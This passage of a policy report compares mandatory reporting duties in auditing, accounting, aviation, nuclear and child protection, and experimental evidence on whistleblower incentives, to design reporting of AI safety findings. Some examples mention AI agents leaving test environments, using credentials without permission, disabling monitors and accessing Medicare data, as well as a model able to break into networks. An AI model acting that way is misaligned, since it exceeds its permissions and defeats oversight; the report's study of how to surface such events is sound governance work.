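- **Senior accountants within the company**, such as directors and finance chiefs, must also raise it with their superiors or the board. Because they have the power to do so, they are expected to take appropriate steps to put right the consequences and prevent a repeat, and to decide whether to tell the external auditor.
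- **Other accountants within the company** must inform their immediate superior, or someone higher if the superior seems to be involved.
- **Accountants who provide other services**, such as tax advice, must discuss it with management and consider whether further action is needed.

Further action can include telling an outside authority. The code doesn't require this, but under the code such a report doesn't violate confidentiality if local law permits it. The code reserves a junior accountant's report to an authority for exceptional circumstances. It sets no fixed deadline, but an accountant who has reason to believe that a breach is imminent and would cause substantial harm may go to an authority immediately.

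Whether someone must report depends on their power to stop the problem and how much they know about it. A finance chief can stop a payment. A bookkeeper who sees one odd invoice may not know the explanation for it, and Larkfield's contractor might be in the same position with his one transcript.

Under the code, the accountant also considers whether an authority can receive the information and whether the law offers robust protection against liability and retaliation, so the case for reporting is stronger where these exist. In 2012, the board that writes the code proposed requiring auditors to disclose some suspected illegal acts to an authority. After critics objected, the board made disclosure a right instead of a duty, partly because the code applies in many countries, some of which would not have protected the accountant. That reason doesn't apply to a legislature, which can create the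 duty and the protection in the same law.

Enforcement falls to the professional bodies that adopt the code, so the usual penalty is professional discipline.

An auditor that resigns over a suspected breach must give the relevant facts to the proposed successor on request, even if the client refuses permission, unless the law forbids it. A company therefore can't keep its new auditor uninformed simply by replacing the old one. This small provision is worth copying for IVOs, because it would make switching to a new IVO less useful to a developer without banning it.

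### European aviation asks for events, including honest mistakes

The rules described so far all concern breaches of law or problems with the accounts. Aviation regulators mainly want to know about dangers, whether or not anyone did anything wrong, so their reporting system is closer to what is needed for AI safety findings.

EU Regulation 376/2014 defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers, or could endanger if nobody deals with it, an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else. A companion regulation lists the types that people must report, from near collisions to bird strikes. The main regulation then names the people who have to report them:

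- the pilot in command, or the next crew member in the chain of command if the pilot can't
- people who design, manufacture, maintain or modify aircraft
- people who sign certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly
- air traffic staff whose functions need official authorisation
- people responsible for airport safety management
- people who install, maintain or inspect air navigation facilities
- ground handlers, including those who fuel, load and de-ice aircraft

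Each has 72 hours to report after becoming aware of the event, barring exceptional circumstances. They normally report through their employer's system, but they can also report to the authority. The employer then has up to 72 hours to pass on a mandatory report, so the authority should receive it within six days. If the employer finds an actual or potential risk, it must send the first results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months.

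Anyone outside the listed roles can report voluntarily, and people in those roles can voluntarily report events that aren't on the list. A cabin cleaner who sees a cracked panel has no duty to report it, but a cleaner who does report it gets broadly the same protection as a mechanic who is required to.

That protection is generous because people often incriminate themselves by reporting. Employers may not penalise staff or contractors because of information in a report, and national authorities generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches they learn of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a manifest, severe disregard of an obvious risk. Member states set the penalties for breaking the regulation.

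The authorities deliberately give up some chances to punish careless people in exchange for information, on the theory that a pilot who expects punishment won't describe the mistake that nearly caused a crash. The closest equivalent in AI would be an engineer whose misconfigured test environment let a model onto the internet. The whistleblower laws and bills described earlier are written mainly for employees who expose someone else's conduct, rather than for someone reporting her own mistake.

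### American nuclear law makes executives personally liable

An aircraft mechanic in Europe can have a duty to report safety occurrences under Regulation 376/2014. In the US nuclear industry, the rule on defects, 10 CFR Part 21, instead requires individual directors and "responsible officers", meaning those with executive authority over the work, to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule covers companies that build, own or operate licensed nuclear facilities or supply them with basic components.

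In the US nuclear industry, directors and responsible officers must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when they obtain information that reasonably indicates a defect, or a breach of the nuclear safety rules, that could create a substantial safety hazard. A substantial safety hazard is a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. They are excused only if they actually know that the NRC has already been adequately informed. A director or responsible officer who knowingly and consciously fails to give notice personally faces a civil penalty.

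Executives could protect themselves by not finding out about defects, so Part 21 requires the company to have procedures for informing them. Suppose an engineer at a pump manufacturer finds that a batch of seals may crack. The company must evaluate the problem within 60 days of discovery or send the NRC an interim report explaining why it needs longer. If the evaluation confirms a reportable defect, the company must inform an executive within five working days. The executive then has two days to give initial notice and 30 days to send a written report.

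The NRC could therefore wait about ten weeks to be notified. That may be acceptable for a cracked seal, and nuclear plants have much faster rules for emergencies, but it would be far too slow for an AI model due for release in nine days. The timing also starts only when the company completes a document that identifies the problem, so a company that is slow to write the document gains time. The FRONTIER Act would have the same weakness, because the timing would depend on when the IVO makes its determination.

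The engineer has no personal duty to notify the NRC under Part 21, but Part 21 doesn't stop anyone without that duty from reporting, and a separate federal law protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns from retaliation. This division seems fair because executives have the authority to stop a shipment, can see reports from the whole company, and have the most to gain from silence. Engineers can still go to the NRC themselves if an executive ignores them.

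Larkfield's head of safety may not have known about the test result. Under a rule like Part 21, the company would have had to give him the result, and he would then have had to report it.

### What these regimes rely on and AI lacks

| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Protection | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British financial auditors | Auditor | Reasonable belief in a materially significant breach or risk of failure | Financial regulator, as soon as practicable | Report breaks no duty to the client | Fine |
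| US section 10A | Auditor, and the company once its board is told | Material illegal act that the company hasn't remedied | Board, then SEC within one or two business days | No private lawsuit over the report to the SEC | Civil penalty for wilful failure at the last stage |
| US Part 205 | Lawyer for a listed company | Credible evidence of a material violation | Chief legal officer, then directors, promptly; SEC optional | No discipline under inconsistent state rules | SEC sanctions, including loss of the right to practise before it |
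| NOCLAR | Accountant, with duties that vary by role | Known or suspected breach of relevant law | Superiors, management or board, no fixed deadline; authority optional | Lawful report to an authority doesn't breach the code | Professional discipline |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Listed aviation roles | Listed event that may pose a significant safety risk | Employer or authority, 72 hours | Limits on punishment for honest mistakes | Set by each member state |
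| US Part 21 | Directors and responsible officers | Defect or breach that could create a substantial safety hazard | NRC, two days after the executive learns of it | Separate law protects workers | Personal civil penalty |

Every duty in the table depends on someone being able to recognise what triggers it. Auditors have accounting standards, and a nuclear supplier can compare a seal with its specification. AI has few such standards. For example, there is no agreed success rate at which a model's ability to break into a simulated network counts as dangerous. Two evaluators who saw a model succeed in four of ten attempts could honestly disagree about whether a legal duty to report had begun.

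Aviation regulators could list near collisions and bird strikes as reportable events without a complete theory of air safety. Governments could similarly list AI events that people can recognise without agreeing on the overall risk, such as an agent leaving its test environment, using credentials it had no permission to use, or disabling a monitor. A list would work less well for dangerous abilities found in tests, because they are a matter of degree.

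Most of these regimes also rely on a licence or official authorisation. Auditors, lawyers, pilots and nuclear operators need permission to do their work, so a regulator knows who owes the duty and can revoke that permission. Researchers at AI developers and ordinary evaluators need no licence. The FRONTIER Act would license IVOs, but not the developers' own staff. Licensing every AI researcher to make a reporting duty enforceable would be a heavy burden, particularly when so few people understand these systems. Part 21 does not need to license individuals, since it can identify an executive by the authority they hold.

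Of the missing pieces, an expert body to receive reports would probably take the longest to build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs people who can judge a report about a pump seal, and it has the power to act on the report. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went to a general inbox for security tips. The EU's AI Office is the closest to a specialist regulator for advanced models, and the United States has no federal body with a general power to stop a dangerous model.

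Expertise alone wouldn't be enough. The FSA had specialist staff and broad powers, and auditors had a legal duty to warn it. Yet in the year before the crisis began, it held no meetings with the auditors of two banks that were about to fail.

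## Do legal duties produce more and better reports than protections or rewards?

The British audit figures don't show whether a duty produces more reports than a right. Economists and legal scholars have tested this more directly by surveying employees, running laboratory games, and studying records of fraud, money laundering and child abuse. None of their studies concerns AI developers, so what they imply for Larkfield depends on how closely its researcher's situation resembles that of a bank, a bookkeeper at a defrauded company, or a neighbour who suspects child abuse.

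### What a person weighs before reporting

On the simplest economic account, someone who holds a finding will report it if

B + pR + dF > qL

B is the dollar value she places on the benefits of reporting other than payment, such as a clear conscience or a danger averted. R is the reward for reporting, and p is her chance of getting it. F is the penalty for silence, and d is the chance that someone discovers she knew and said nothing. L is what she would lose through retaliation, and q is the chance that it happens.

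| Policy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Lowers q by deterring employers, and lowers L by compensating the reporter |
| Reward | Raises R |
| Fine for silence | Raises F, which has no effect if d is zero |
| Duty with no penalty | Changes none of the money terms, but may raise B |

Suppose Larkfield's researcher has $2 million in equity and thinks she has a 30% chance of losing it if she reports. Her expected loss is $600,000. A law that let her recover three-quarters of any equity she lost would cut this by $450,000, to $150,000. To have the same effect, a fine would have to be $9 million if there were a 5% chance of anyone discovering her silence. A reward would have to be $2.25 million if she had a 20% chance of receiving it.

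These figures are invented, but few legislatures would fine an employee $9 million. For staff with a lot of equity, protection can therefore encourage reporting more than any realistic fine, as long as they trust it. The terms in the inequality are the researcher's own estimates, so a law can change them only if she knows about it.

Protection has a limit too. At best it reduces the right-hand side to zero, so it won't get someone who sees no value in reporting to report. A duty can, though on its own it doesn't change qL.

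### Surveys and a laboratory test of duties, fines and rewards

People don't always respond to incentives as the inequality predicts. *The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) used a series of experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to compare four legal mechanisms for getting people to report illegal conduct: money, protection, a duty, and liability for staying silent. In some cases, offering a reward led to less reporting.

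Rewards may discourage some reports, although the inequality implies that they can only help. One explanation is "motivational crowding out", in which an outside incentive weakens a motive a person already had. Someone appalled by her company's conduct may be ready to report it because she thinks it is right. A payment could make her report look like a sale, to her colleagues and to herself, so B falls as R rises. Someone who barely minds the misconduct has little moral motive to lose and may report only if paid. If this is right, rewards should work worst on the people who care most, which would include many AI safety researchers.

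A survey of this kind asks people what they would do, and they may overestimate how ethically they would act. Feldman and Lobel found signs of a "holier-than-thou effect", the tendency to think oneself more ethical than others. *Whistleblowing: Incentives and situational determinants* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) also cites research in which people's stated intention to blow the whistle poorly predicted whether they did so.

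They therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which choices had consequences. One player could increase his profit at other people's expense. Players who learned of this could inform an authority, which could punish him. In some versions the potential reporters were simply told to report, in others they faced a fine for staying silent, and in others they could earn a reward.

In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, fines, rewards and bare commands all increased reporting, and fines had the strongest effect. This may be because most people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. A purely rational, risk-neutral player would treat a $100 fine for silence and a $100 reward for reporting alike, because each makes reporting $100 more attractive. Since commands worked without penalties, legislators may be able to increase reporting without punishing employees. Schmolke and Utikal suggest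 that a law can change what people want to do, or what others expect of them, without any enforcement.

Outside a laboratory, however, a fine for staying silent may be unenforceable. As Schmolke and Utikal point out, governments turn to whistleblowers because they can't find the evidence themselves, and a government that can't find the evidence will also struggle to find out who had it. A reward avoids this problem because people with information come forward to claim it.

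Players harmed by the misconduct were also more likely to report it than players who were unaffected or who profited from it. An employee whose shares will rise if Larkfield releases its model on time is like the players who profited, so she may need more encouragement to report than someone with no shares.

### Protection brought more true reports and more false ones

Schmolke and Utikal didn't test protection. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, did, in a game that also let people make false reports. Their main comparison involved 240 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, who played 30 rounds in groups of four. Each round went as follows:

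1. An employer chose whether to misbehave, which earned the employer points and cost a bystander points.
2. An employee saw the choice and could ask a prosecutor to investigate.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and decided whether to pay for an investigation, which always revealed the truth.
4. The employer could dismiss the employee.

Half of the employees were less productive than the replacement an employer could hire, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they reported. In the version with protection, an employer couldn't dismiss anyone who had reported, even if the report was false. This was meant to represent laws that protect anyone who reports with a reasonable belief, in cases where a false claim looks reasonable enough to pass.

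| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported when there was none | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employees who reported when there was none | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that led to an investigation | 93% | 65% |
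| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection led many more employees to report real misconduct, but false reports rose even more steeply, especially among employees who expected to lose their jobs. Prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports, so more misconduct went undetected, and employers didn't misbehave any less.

The prosecutors' caution was partly rational. Given the points at stake, an investigation was worthwhile only if the chance of misconduct was above two-thirds. The share of true reports was 71% without protection, just above that threshold, and 58% with protection, below it.

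That can't be the whole explanation, though. In another version of the experiment, employees were safe from dismissal only if an investigation confirmed their report. False reports fell to 19% among unproductive employees and 5% among productive ones, and 76% of reports were true. Prosecutors still investigated only 79% of reports, the same share as in a companion version in which only 54% were true. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may undervalue reports once they know that reporters have protection. In a 2017 version of the paper, they put more of the blame on false reports.

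The number of false reports in the game is probably a poor guide to how many AI employees would make. Employees in the game risked nothing by reporting falsely, while doing so in real life can damage a career even when the law forbids retaliation, so the researchers expect fewer false claims in practice. The prosecutors' behaviour is more worrying, because an official who receives reports from protected AI staff could easily make the same mistake of assuming that the staff are reporting to protect their jobs.

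Making protection depend on confirmation would be a bad solution, and Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend it, because courts can take years to establish the truth. They mention a German geriatric nurse who truthfully reported her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights took her side. Larkfield's researcher might have to wait even longer for proof, since her finding concerns what a model could do, and perhaps nobody will ever use the model to attack a real network.

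### Who exposed corporate fraud

For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied all 216 reported frauds in US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They identified who had brought each fraud to light.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors, the media or the SEC did. In a 2007 version of the study, the shares were 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for auditors and the media, and 6% for the SEC. People and bodies with an explicit mandate to detect fraud found 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards.

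Auditors in those years had a legal duty to report under section 10A, and most employees had none, yet employees exposed more frauds. This shows that an auditor's duty is no substitute for employees who are willing to talk, but not that duties are ineffective. A large company has one audit firm and thousands of employees, so employees could expose more frauds in total even though each one was very unlikely to expose any. The study also leaves out frauds that an auditor stopped with a private warning and frauds that nobody discovered.

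The study is more informative about rewards. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Employees exposed a significantly larger share of frauds where this law applied. In the 2007 version, Dyck and colleagues reported that these rewards helped detect fraud without increasing frivolous lawsuits. By contrast, their later abstract describes reputation as a weak incentive, except for journalists covering large cases.

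This seems to contradict Feldman and Lobel's finding that a reward can backfire, but the size of the rewards may explain the difference. A modest payment might offend an employee's conscience without covering her losses, whereas a share of a large recovery could make up for a lost career. Under the False Claims Act, an employee also gets nothing if her claim recovers nothing, so she has much less reason to make things up than participants in the Hamburg game had.

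Rewards would be harder to use for AI safety findings because rewards are usually paid out of a penalty. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects, and only when the sanctions exceed $1 million. If Larkfield finds a dangerous ability and breaks no law, there is no penalty to share. Even if Larkfield did violate SB 53, a 30% share of the maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, much less than many AI engineers could lose in equity.

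Someone who earns a share of a penalty also has a reason to wait until the violation is complete, by which time Larkfield may have released the model. A government could avoid both problems by paying fixed awards from a public fund for useful warnings. But *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* identifies a further risk, that people will skip their employer's internal channels to claim a reward from the authorities. This would matter at an AI developer because the staff who could fix a model fastest work there.

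### When penalties for silence make reports less useful

A heavy fine for silence can produce too many reports. Banks in many countries must tell the authorities about transactions that might be money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents a formal model of how banks respond. In the model, a bank monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones. The government can't investigate every transaction, so it uses the reports to choose among them. It fines a bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be laundering.

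Suppose each report costs a bank $50 in staff time, the fine for failing to report a case of money laundering is $5,000, and the government eventually discovers every case the bank misses. The bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being laundering. If the fine rises to $500,000, it saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 0.01% chance. Nearly all of the extra reports will be about innocent customers.

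Takáts writes in the published article's abstract that more reports can mean less information. If a bank reported every transaction, the government couldn't tell from the reports which ones to investigate. Takáts finds the available evidence consistent with the model.

Italian evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections, using other banks to allow for general trends. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities intervened afterwards. The increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the "crying wolf" theory would suggest.

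The two results are compatible, because stronger enforcement doesn't have to mean a larger fine for every omission. An inspector can ask how a bank decides what to report, and can criticise a bank that reports everything as well as one that reports nothing. The Gujarat experiment also combined new incentives with checks on whether the auditors' reports were accurate. For AI, this suggests inspecting how an IVO reaches its conclusions as well as threatening its licence if it misses a danger. An IVO could also rank its findings by seriousness, so that the government would know where to start even if the IVO reported everything to protect itself.

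### What happened when everyone had to report child abuse

Fines can dilute reports, and so can extending a duty to people who are bad at recognising the problem. All US states require people who work with children, such as doctors and teachers, to report suspected abuse. Some require everyone to, which researchers call universal mandatory reporting.

*Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared 15 jurisdictions that had a universal duty to report with 30 that did not. It examined records of 204,414 children reported as victims of physical abuse in 2013.

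The universal duty seemed to have more effect on who reported abuse than on how much abuse was uncovered. Parents, relatives, neighbours and other nonprofessionals made about 20% of the reports in jurisdictions where everyone had to report, and 14% elsewhere. But the two groups of jurisdictions didn't differ significantly in their rates of total reports or confirmed reports.

The quality of reports did differ. After adjusting for the characteristics of the children and their carers, Ho and colleagues estimated that a nonprofessional's report had about a 1 in 8 chance of being confirmed when it was voluntary, and less than a 1 in 15 chance when the law required it. Professionals' reports were also less likely to be confirmed under a universal duty, but the difference was roughly half as large.

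Of the places with a universal duty, Delaware had the strictest fines for failing to report. Its report rate was almost four times the overall rate, but its rate of confirmed abuse was about the same as elsewhere. Single states can be misleading, however. Utah also had a universal duty, and its rates of reports and confirmed abuse were both high. Vermont had no universal duty and the highest report rate of all.

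Mental health staff also made a smaller share of the reports in places with a universal duty (5.3%) than in places without one (8.4%). The share from social services was lower too, at 7.0% compared with 12.4%. Ho and colleagues suggest that these professionals may assume someone else will report, although neighbours may also have reached the authorities first. A duty covering everyone at Larkfield could similarly lead its safety team to leave reporting to others, even though the team's reports would probably be the most useful.

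The study compares places at one point in time, so it can't show that the universal duty caused the difference. States define and confirm abuse differently, and those with a universal duty may differ in other ways. Investigators may also fail to confirm a true report because they lack evidence. Earlier research that Ho and colleagues cite linked a universal duty to more confirmed cases of neglect. But Child Trends, a research organisation, found using 2019 data that mandated reporting policies overall did not promote accurate detection of neglect.

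Duties limited to professionals have a somewhat better record. After states introduced them, confirmed reports rose substantially and child deaths fell, although other changes over the same decades could have contributed. So the evidence is stronger against extending a duty to everyone than against having one at all.

The effect of a professional duty to report depends on when people think it applies. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared how suspicious paediatricians had to be before reporting in the United States, which has a duty to report, and Germany, which doesn't. It concluded that inconsistencies in individual doctors' own judgements influenced reporting more than the law did. AI evaluators have fewer agreed standards than doctors, so they would probably be even less consistent under a duty to report any "reasonable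 suspicion" of serious danger.

### Twenty reports or two hundred?

More reports help only if someone can examine them. Suppose a regulator can examine 50 reports a year. If AI workers had a protected right to report, it would receive 20 reports, 8 of which describe a real danger. If every worker had a duty to report, it would receive 200, of which 10 describe a real danger.

Under the right, the regulator can examine every report, and it finds all 8 real dangers. The duty brings in reports of 10 real dangers, but the regulator can examine only a quarter of the reports. If it chooses them at random, it should expect to find 2.5 of the dangers, and there is about a 5% chance that it would find none. To expect to find 8, it would have to examine 160 reports, more than three times as many as it can.

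A sensible regulator would not choose reports at random, so the comparison depends on how well the regulator can sort them before examining them. The table assumes that officials first skim every report and mark some as urgent. They then examine the urgent reports, choosing among them at random if there are more than 50, and fill any remaining places with other reports.

| How the regulator sorts the 200 reports | Reports marked urgent | Real dangers it expects to find |
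|---|---|---|
| No sorting | None | 2.5 |
| Officials mark 70% of the real reports and 30% of the others | 64 | 5.5 |
| Officials mark 90% of the real reports and 10% of the others | 28 | 9.1 |

The duty does better than the right when officials sort reports very well, but worse when their sorting is mediocre, even if they judge 70% of the reports correctly. Sorting would be difficult for a new regulator, because a short description of an alarming test result can look much like a description of a misunderstood one. Requiring reporters to identify the model, the test and the relevant log would make sorting easier.

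A higher threshold for reporting could also help. Suppose the duty covered only serious results that the reporter had seen directly, and this reduced the 200 reports to 45 but excluded one of the 10 real ones. The regulator could then examine every report and find 9 dangers. If the threshold excluded three real reports, the regulator would find only 7, fewer than under a right to report.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of 200 reports. In the example, the share of reports that are real falls from 40% to 5%. The drop in Ho and colleagues' study was much smaller. The confirmation rate fell by about half for nonprofessionals, and only from 13.9% to 11.9% for all reports. If a duty on AI workers produced 50 reports, 10 of them real, the share would fall by half, but the regulator could examine every report and the duty would be clearly better. A duty limited to a few dozen safety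 staff might well produce numbers like these, while one that covered every employee of every developer could easily produce more than 200 reports.

The regulator also shouldn't spend all its time on reported cases. If it inspected Larkfield only after receiving a report, Larkfield could infer from each inspection that somebody had reported it. Mechtenberg and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) in which the policy that best shields a whistleblower doesn't follow reports too closely. Some inspections without a report would make it harder for Larkfield to infer that its researcher had reported it, but would leave fewer inspections for following up reports.

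### Would a duty discourage people from looking?

A duty to disclose findings can discourage people from looking for them, because they can avoid the penalty for hiding a problem by never learning of it. Someone with only a right to report loses little by running a test, since she can stay silent about a bad result, but under a duty she could be fined for that silence. The contractor who read one strange transcript might then read the next one less carefully.

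The developer probably has a stronger incentive than any employee to avoid learning about dangers. Suppose Larkfield could run an extra test for $100,000, with a 10% chance of revealing a danger that somebody must report, and the report would delay the release at a cost of $20 million. If Larkfield would otherwise have kept a bad result quiet, the duty to report raises the expected cost of the test from $100,000 to $2.1 million. Larkfield might still run it to avoid lawsuits or because it wants a safe product, but a manager who already had doubts about the test would have another reason to cancel it.

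The studies described here provide almost no evidence on how common this would be. In both laboratory games, the potential reporters learned of the misconduct automatically, so they could not avoid finding out. The child abuse records begin with a report, so they omit teachers who chose not to ask about a bruise.

Money-laundering law deals with the problem by requiring banks to monitor transactions as well as report them. In Takáts's model, a bank is fined if it missed the laundering, whether or not anyone there suspected it. The same approach could work for evaluators and a developer's testing staff, whose job is to look for problems. If a law or a safety framework required a test for network attacks, an inspector could check whether Larkfield had run it. Proving that a test is missing from the records is much easier than proving that a person knew something and kept quiet, so even a modest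 fine for skipping the test might be a credible threat.

This approach has a drawback, because fining people for missing a danger, rather than for hiding one, brings back the pressure to report everything. A penalty for skipping a required test avoids most of that pressure, since an evaluator can avoid the penalty by running the test and doesn't need to file a report just to be safe. But it covers only the tests that somebody thought to require. Larkfield's researcher may have found the network attack because she was curious and tried something that wasn't on any list, which a penalty for skipping required tests wouldn't have encouraged her to do.

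## Who should receive a safety finding, and when may it be made public?

Suppose Larkfield's researcher runs her unlisted test and sees the model break into the network. She can tell her employer, a government body or the public, and they differ a good deal in what they can do about it.

| | Internal report | External report | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Managers can act the same day | Days to months | News spreads within hours, but nobody has to respond |
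| Power to act | Can cancel the release or retrain the model | Depends on the law | Pressure only |
| Technical competence | High; staff can repeat the test | Uneven | Uneven, and outsiders can't see the logs |
| Main risk | Managers bury the result or punish the reporter | Officials leave it in a queue, or keep it quiet for reasons of their own | Details help attackers, and nobody can take them back |

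The developer is usually the best recipient of a safety finding if it wants to know, and it also has the most to lose from a delay. OpenAI, for example, kept quiet about its agents' posts on the German wiki and published its disclosure scheme only after outsiders had reported the posts. Publicity probably helped bring about the scheme, though the company may already have been planning it.

A government can warn a victim who doesn't know about an attack, and can read a confidential log without publishing it, but it needs legal power to stop a model. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but they aren't law yet (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Officials can also have bad reasons for silence. If Larkfield's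 model is good at breaking into networks, an intelligence agency might keep that secret so it can use the model.

An official who is willing to act on a safety finding still needs to know whom to contact next. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails. He suggests adapting shared protocols, advance commitments and standing meeting places from nuclear safety and pandemic planning. OpenAI's Medicare warning, for example, moved slowly through the Australian government.

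SB 53 doesn't require the researcher to tell her manager before she goes to the state Attorney General. With nine days left before the release, she should probably tell both on the same day.

Developers can also warn each other, which is useful because a rival's model may have the same weakness. Through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says it is unclear how they use the agreement.

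### The channels in California, in Europe and inside developers

California divides safety reports between two offices. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. Every three months, large developers also send that office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, as Kodama and Chen explain. Employees who want SB 53's whistleblower protection report dangers to the Attorney General.

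This division could lead people to report to the wrong office. The Office of Emergency Services also accepts incident reports from the public, but it isn't on SB 53's list of protected recipients. If the researcher sends her result there and Larkfield has broken no law, she may have no protection. Each office might also have only half of the evidence, with Larkfield's reassuring summary in one and her test log in the other. SB 53 lets them pass reports to other agencies, but someone has to notice that the two documents are related.

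Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, says the office offered interim contact details for reporting incidents when it had not yet released its official reporting system. The guide also advises companies to define "discover" for themselves, because SB 53 doesn't define it and the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. A developer that counts an incident as discovered only after a full investigation could delay its report by weeks.

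The EU's AI Office has run an online whistleblower tool since November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still answer follow-up questions. Gitau and colleagues' analysis has four authors, two of whom advised on the tool. The AI Office also receives developers' incident reports, with updates at least every four weeks on unresolved incidents and a final report within 60 days of resolution. It is therefore better placed than either Californian office to compare an employee's account with her employer's.

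SB 53 requires large developers to give their risk staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update the reporter every month on the investigation. Monthly updates are too slow when a release is nine days away. The requirement also doesn't cover someone like Larkfield's contractor, who can't tell whether the transcript he read matters. AIWI's Third Opinion service may suit him better, since it lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information.

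It is unclear how much people use these channels. California should provide some figures soon, because from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must summarise incident reports every year, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports.

### Deciding which reports to examine first

How officials triage incident information is among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, according to Ziosi. Triage here means deciding which reports to examine first and who else needs to hear about them. Officials could start with questions that need little technical knowledge:

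- Will something irreversible happen by a known date?
- Is there a victim who doesn't know?
- Does the report contradict something the developer has told the government or the public?

OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare access would have met the second test, so an official could have called Australia that day without first working out how the agent got in. The Larkfield result meets the third test and perhaps the first.

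The FRONTIER Act would instead sort reports by sender. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer but only "may review" one from a member of the public. That would spare officials from reviewing many weak reports, but an employee who used the public channel might never have her report read. Requiring officials to skim every report and answer the questions above would add little work.

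Any reporting system needs clear definitions and enough staff. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, expected trouble with both, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Experience in cybersecurity gives some support to their concern about definitions. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

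Finding staff may be harder than settling definitions. People who worked on Ziosi's report have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such moves bring expertise into government, but an official may then be judging a company where a former co-author works.

### When may someone go public?

European and British law protect some people who go to the press, usually after they have tried something else. Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects a public disclosure in any of these situations:

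- She reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe there may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority wouldn't deal with the breach effectively, for instance because it is colluding with the employer, or that reporting to it would bring retaliation.

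An authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. A European researcher at Larkfield couldn't wait that long, so she would have to rely on imminent danger as her ground for going public. Her case would be stronger if Larkfield planned to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. A court might find the danger less pressing if Larkfield planned to run the model on its own servers, because it could withdraw the model later.

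The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 sets no waiting period and relies more on judgement. It covers danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who goes public must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also have already told her employer or an official regulator, or expect retaliation if she does. If no official regulator exists for the matter, it is enough that she expects her employer to hide the evidence. She can skip these steps if the problem is exceptionally serious. In judging whether she acted reasonably, a tribunal considers whom she told, so telling a specialist journalist would be safer than posting on social media. The drawback is that the tribunal makes this judgement only after she has gone public.

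American AI law offers less protection for public disclosure. SB 53 does not include the press in its list of recipients, the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not mention public disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Gitau and colleagues would amend the federal whistleblower bill to protect people who go public after an earlier report brought no adequate action within a reasonable period. It would also protect those who reasonably believe that there is an imminent and serious danger, or that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. They would exclude classified information.

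Federal whistleblower law can already protect government employees who go directly to the public, so the claim that letting employees do so is unprecedented in the United States is too strong. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some long flights during a hijacking alert. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that a legal ban on the disclosure took away his protection under that law. The AI bill uses the law's test for danger but not its protection for talking to the press.

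The proposal's futility ground needs tighter wording. It refers to "internal or external channels", which might let someone who distrusts only her managers skip the Attorney General too. Congress could require her to have good reason to distrust both. This would protect a person who can rely on neither, while still sending most findings to officials first.

### Withholding details without hiding the finding

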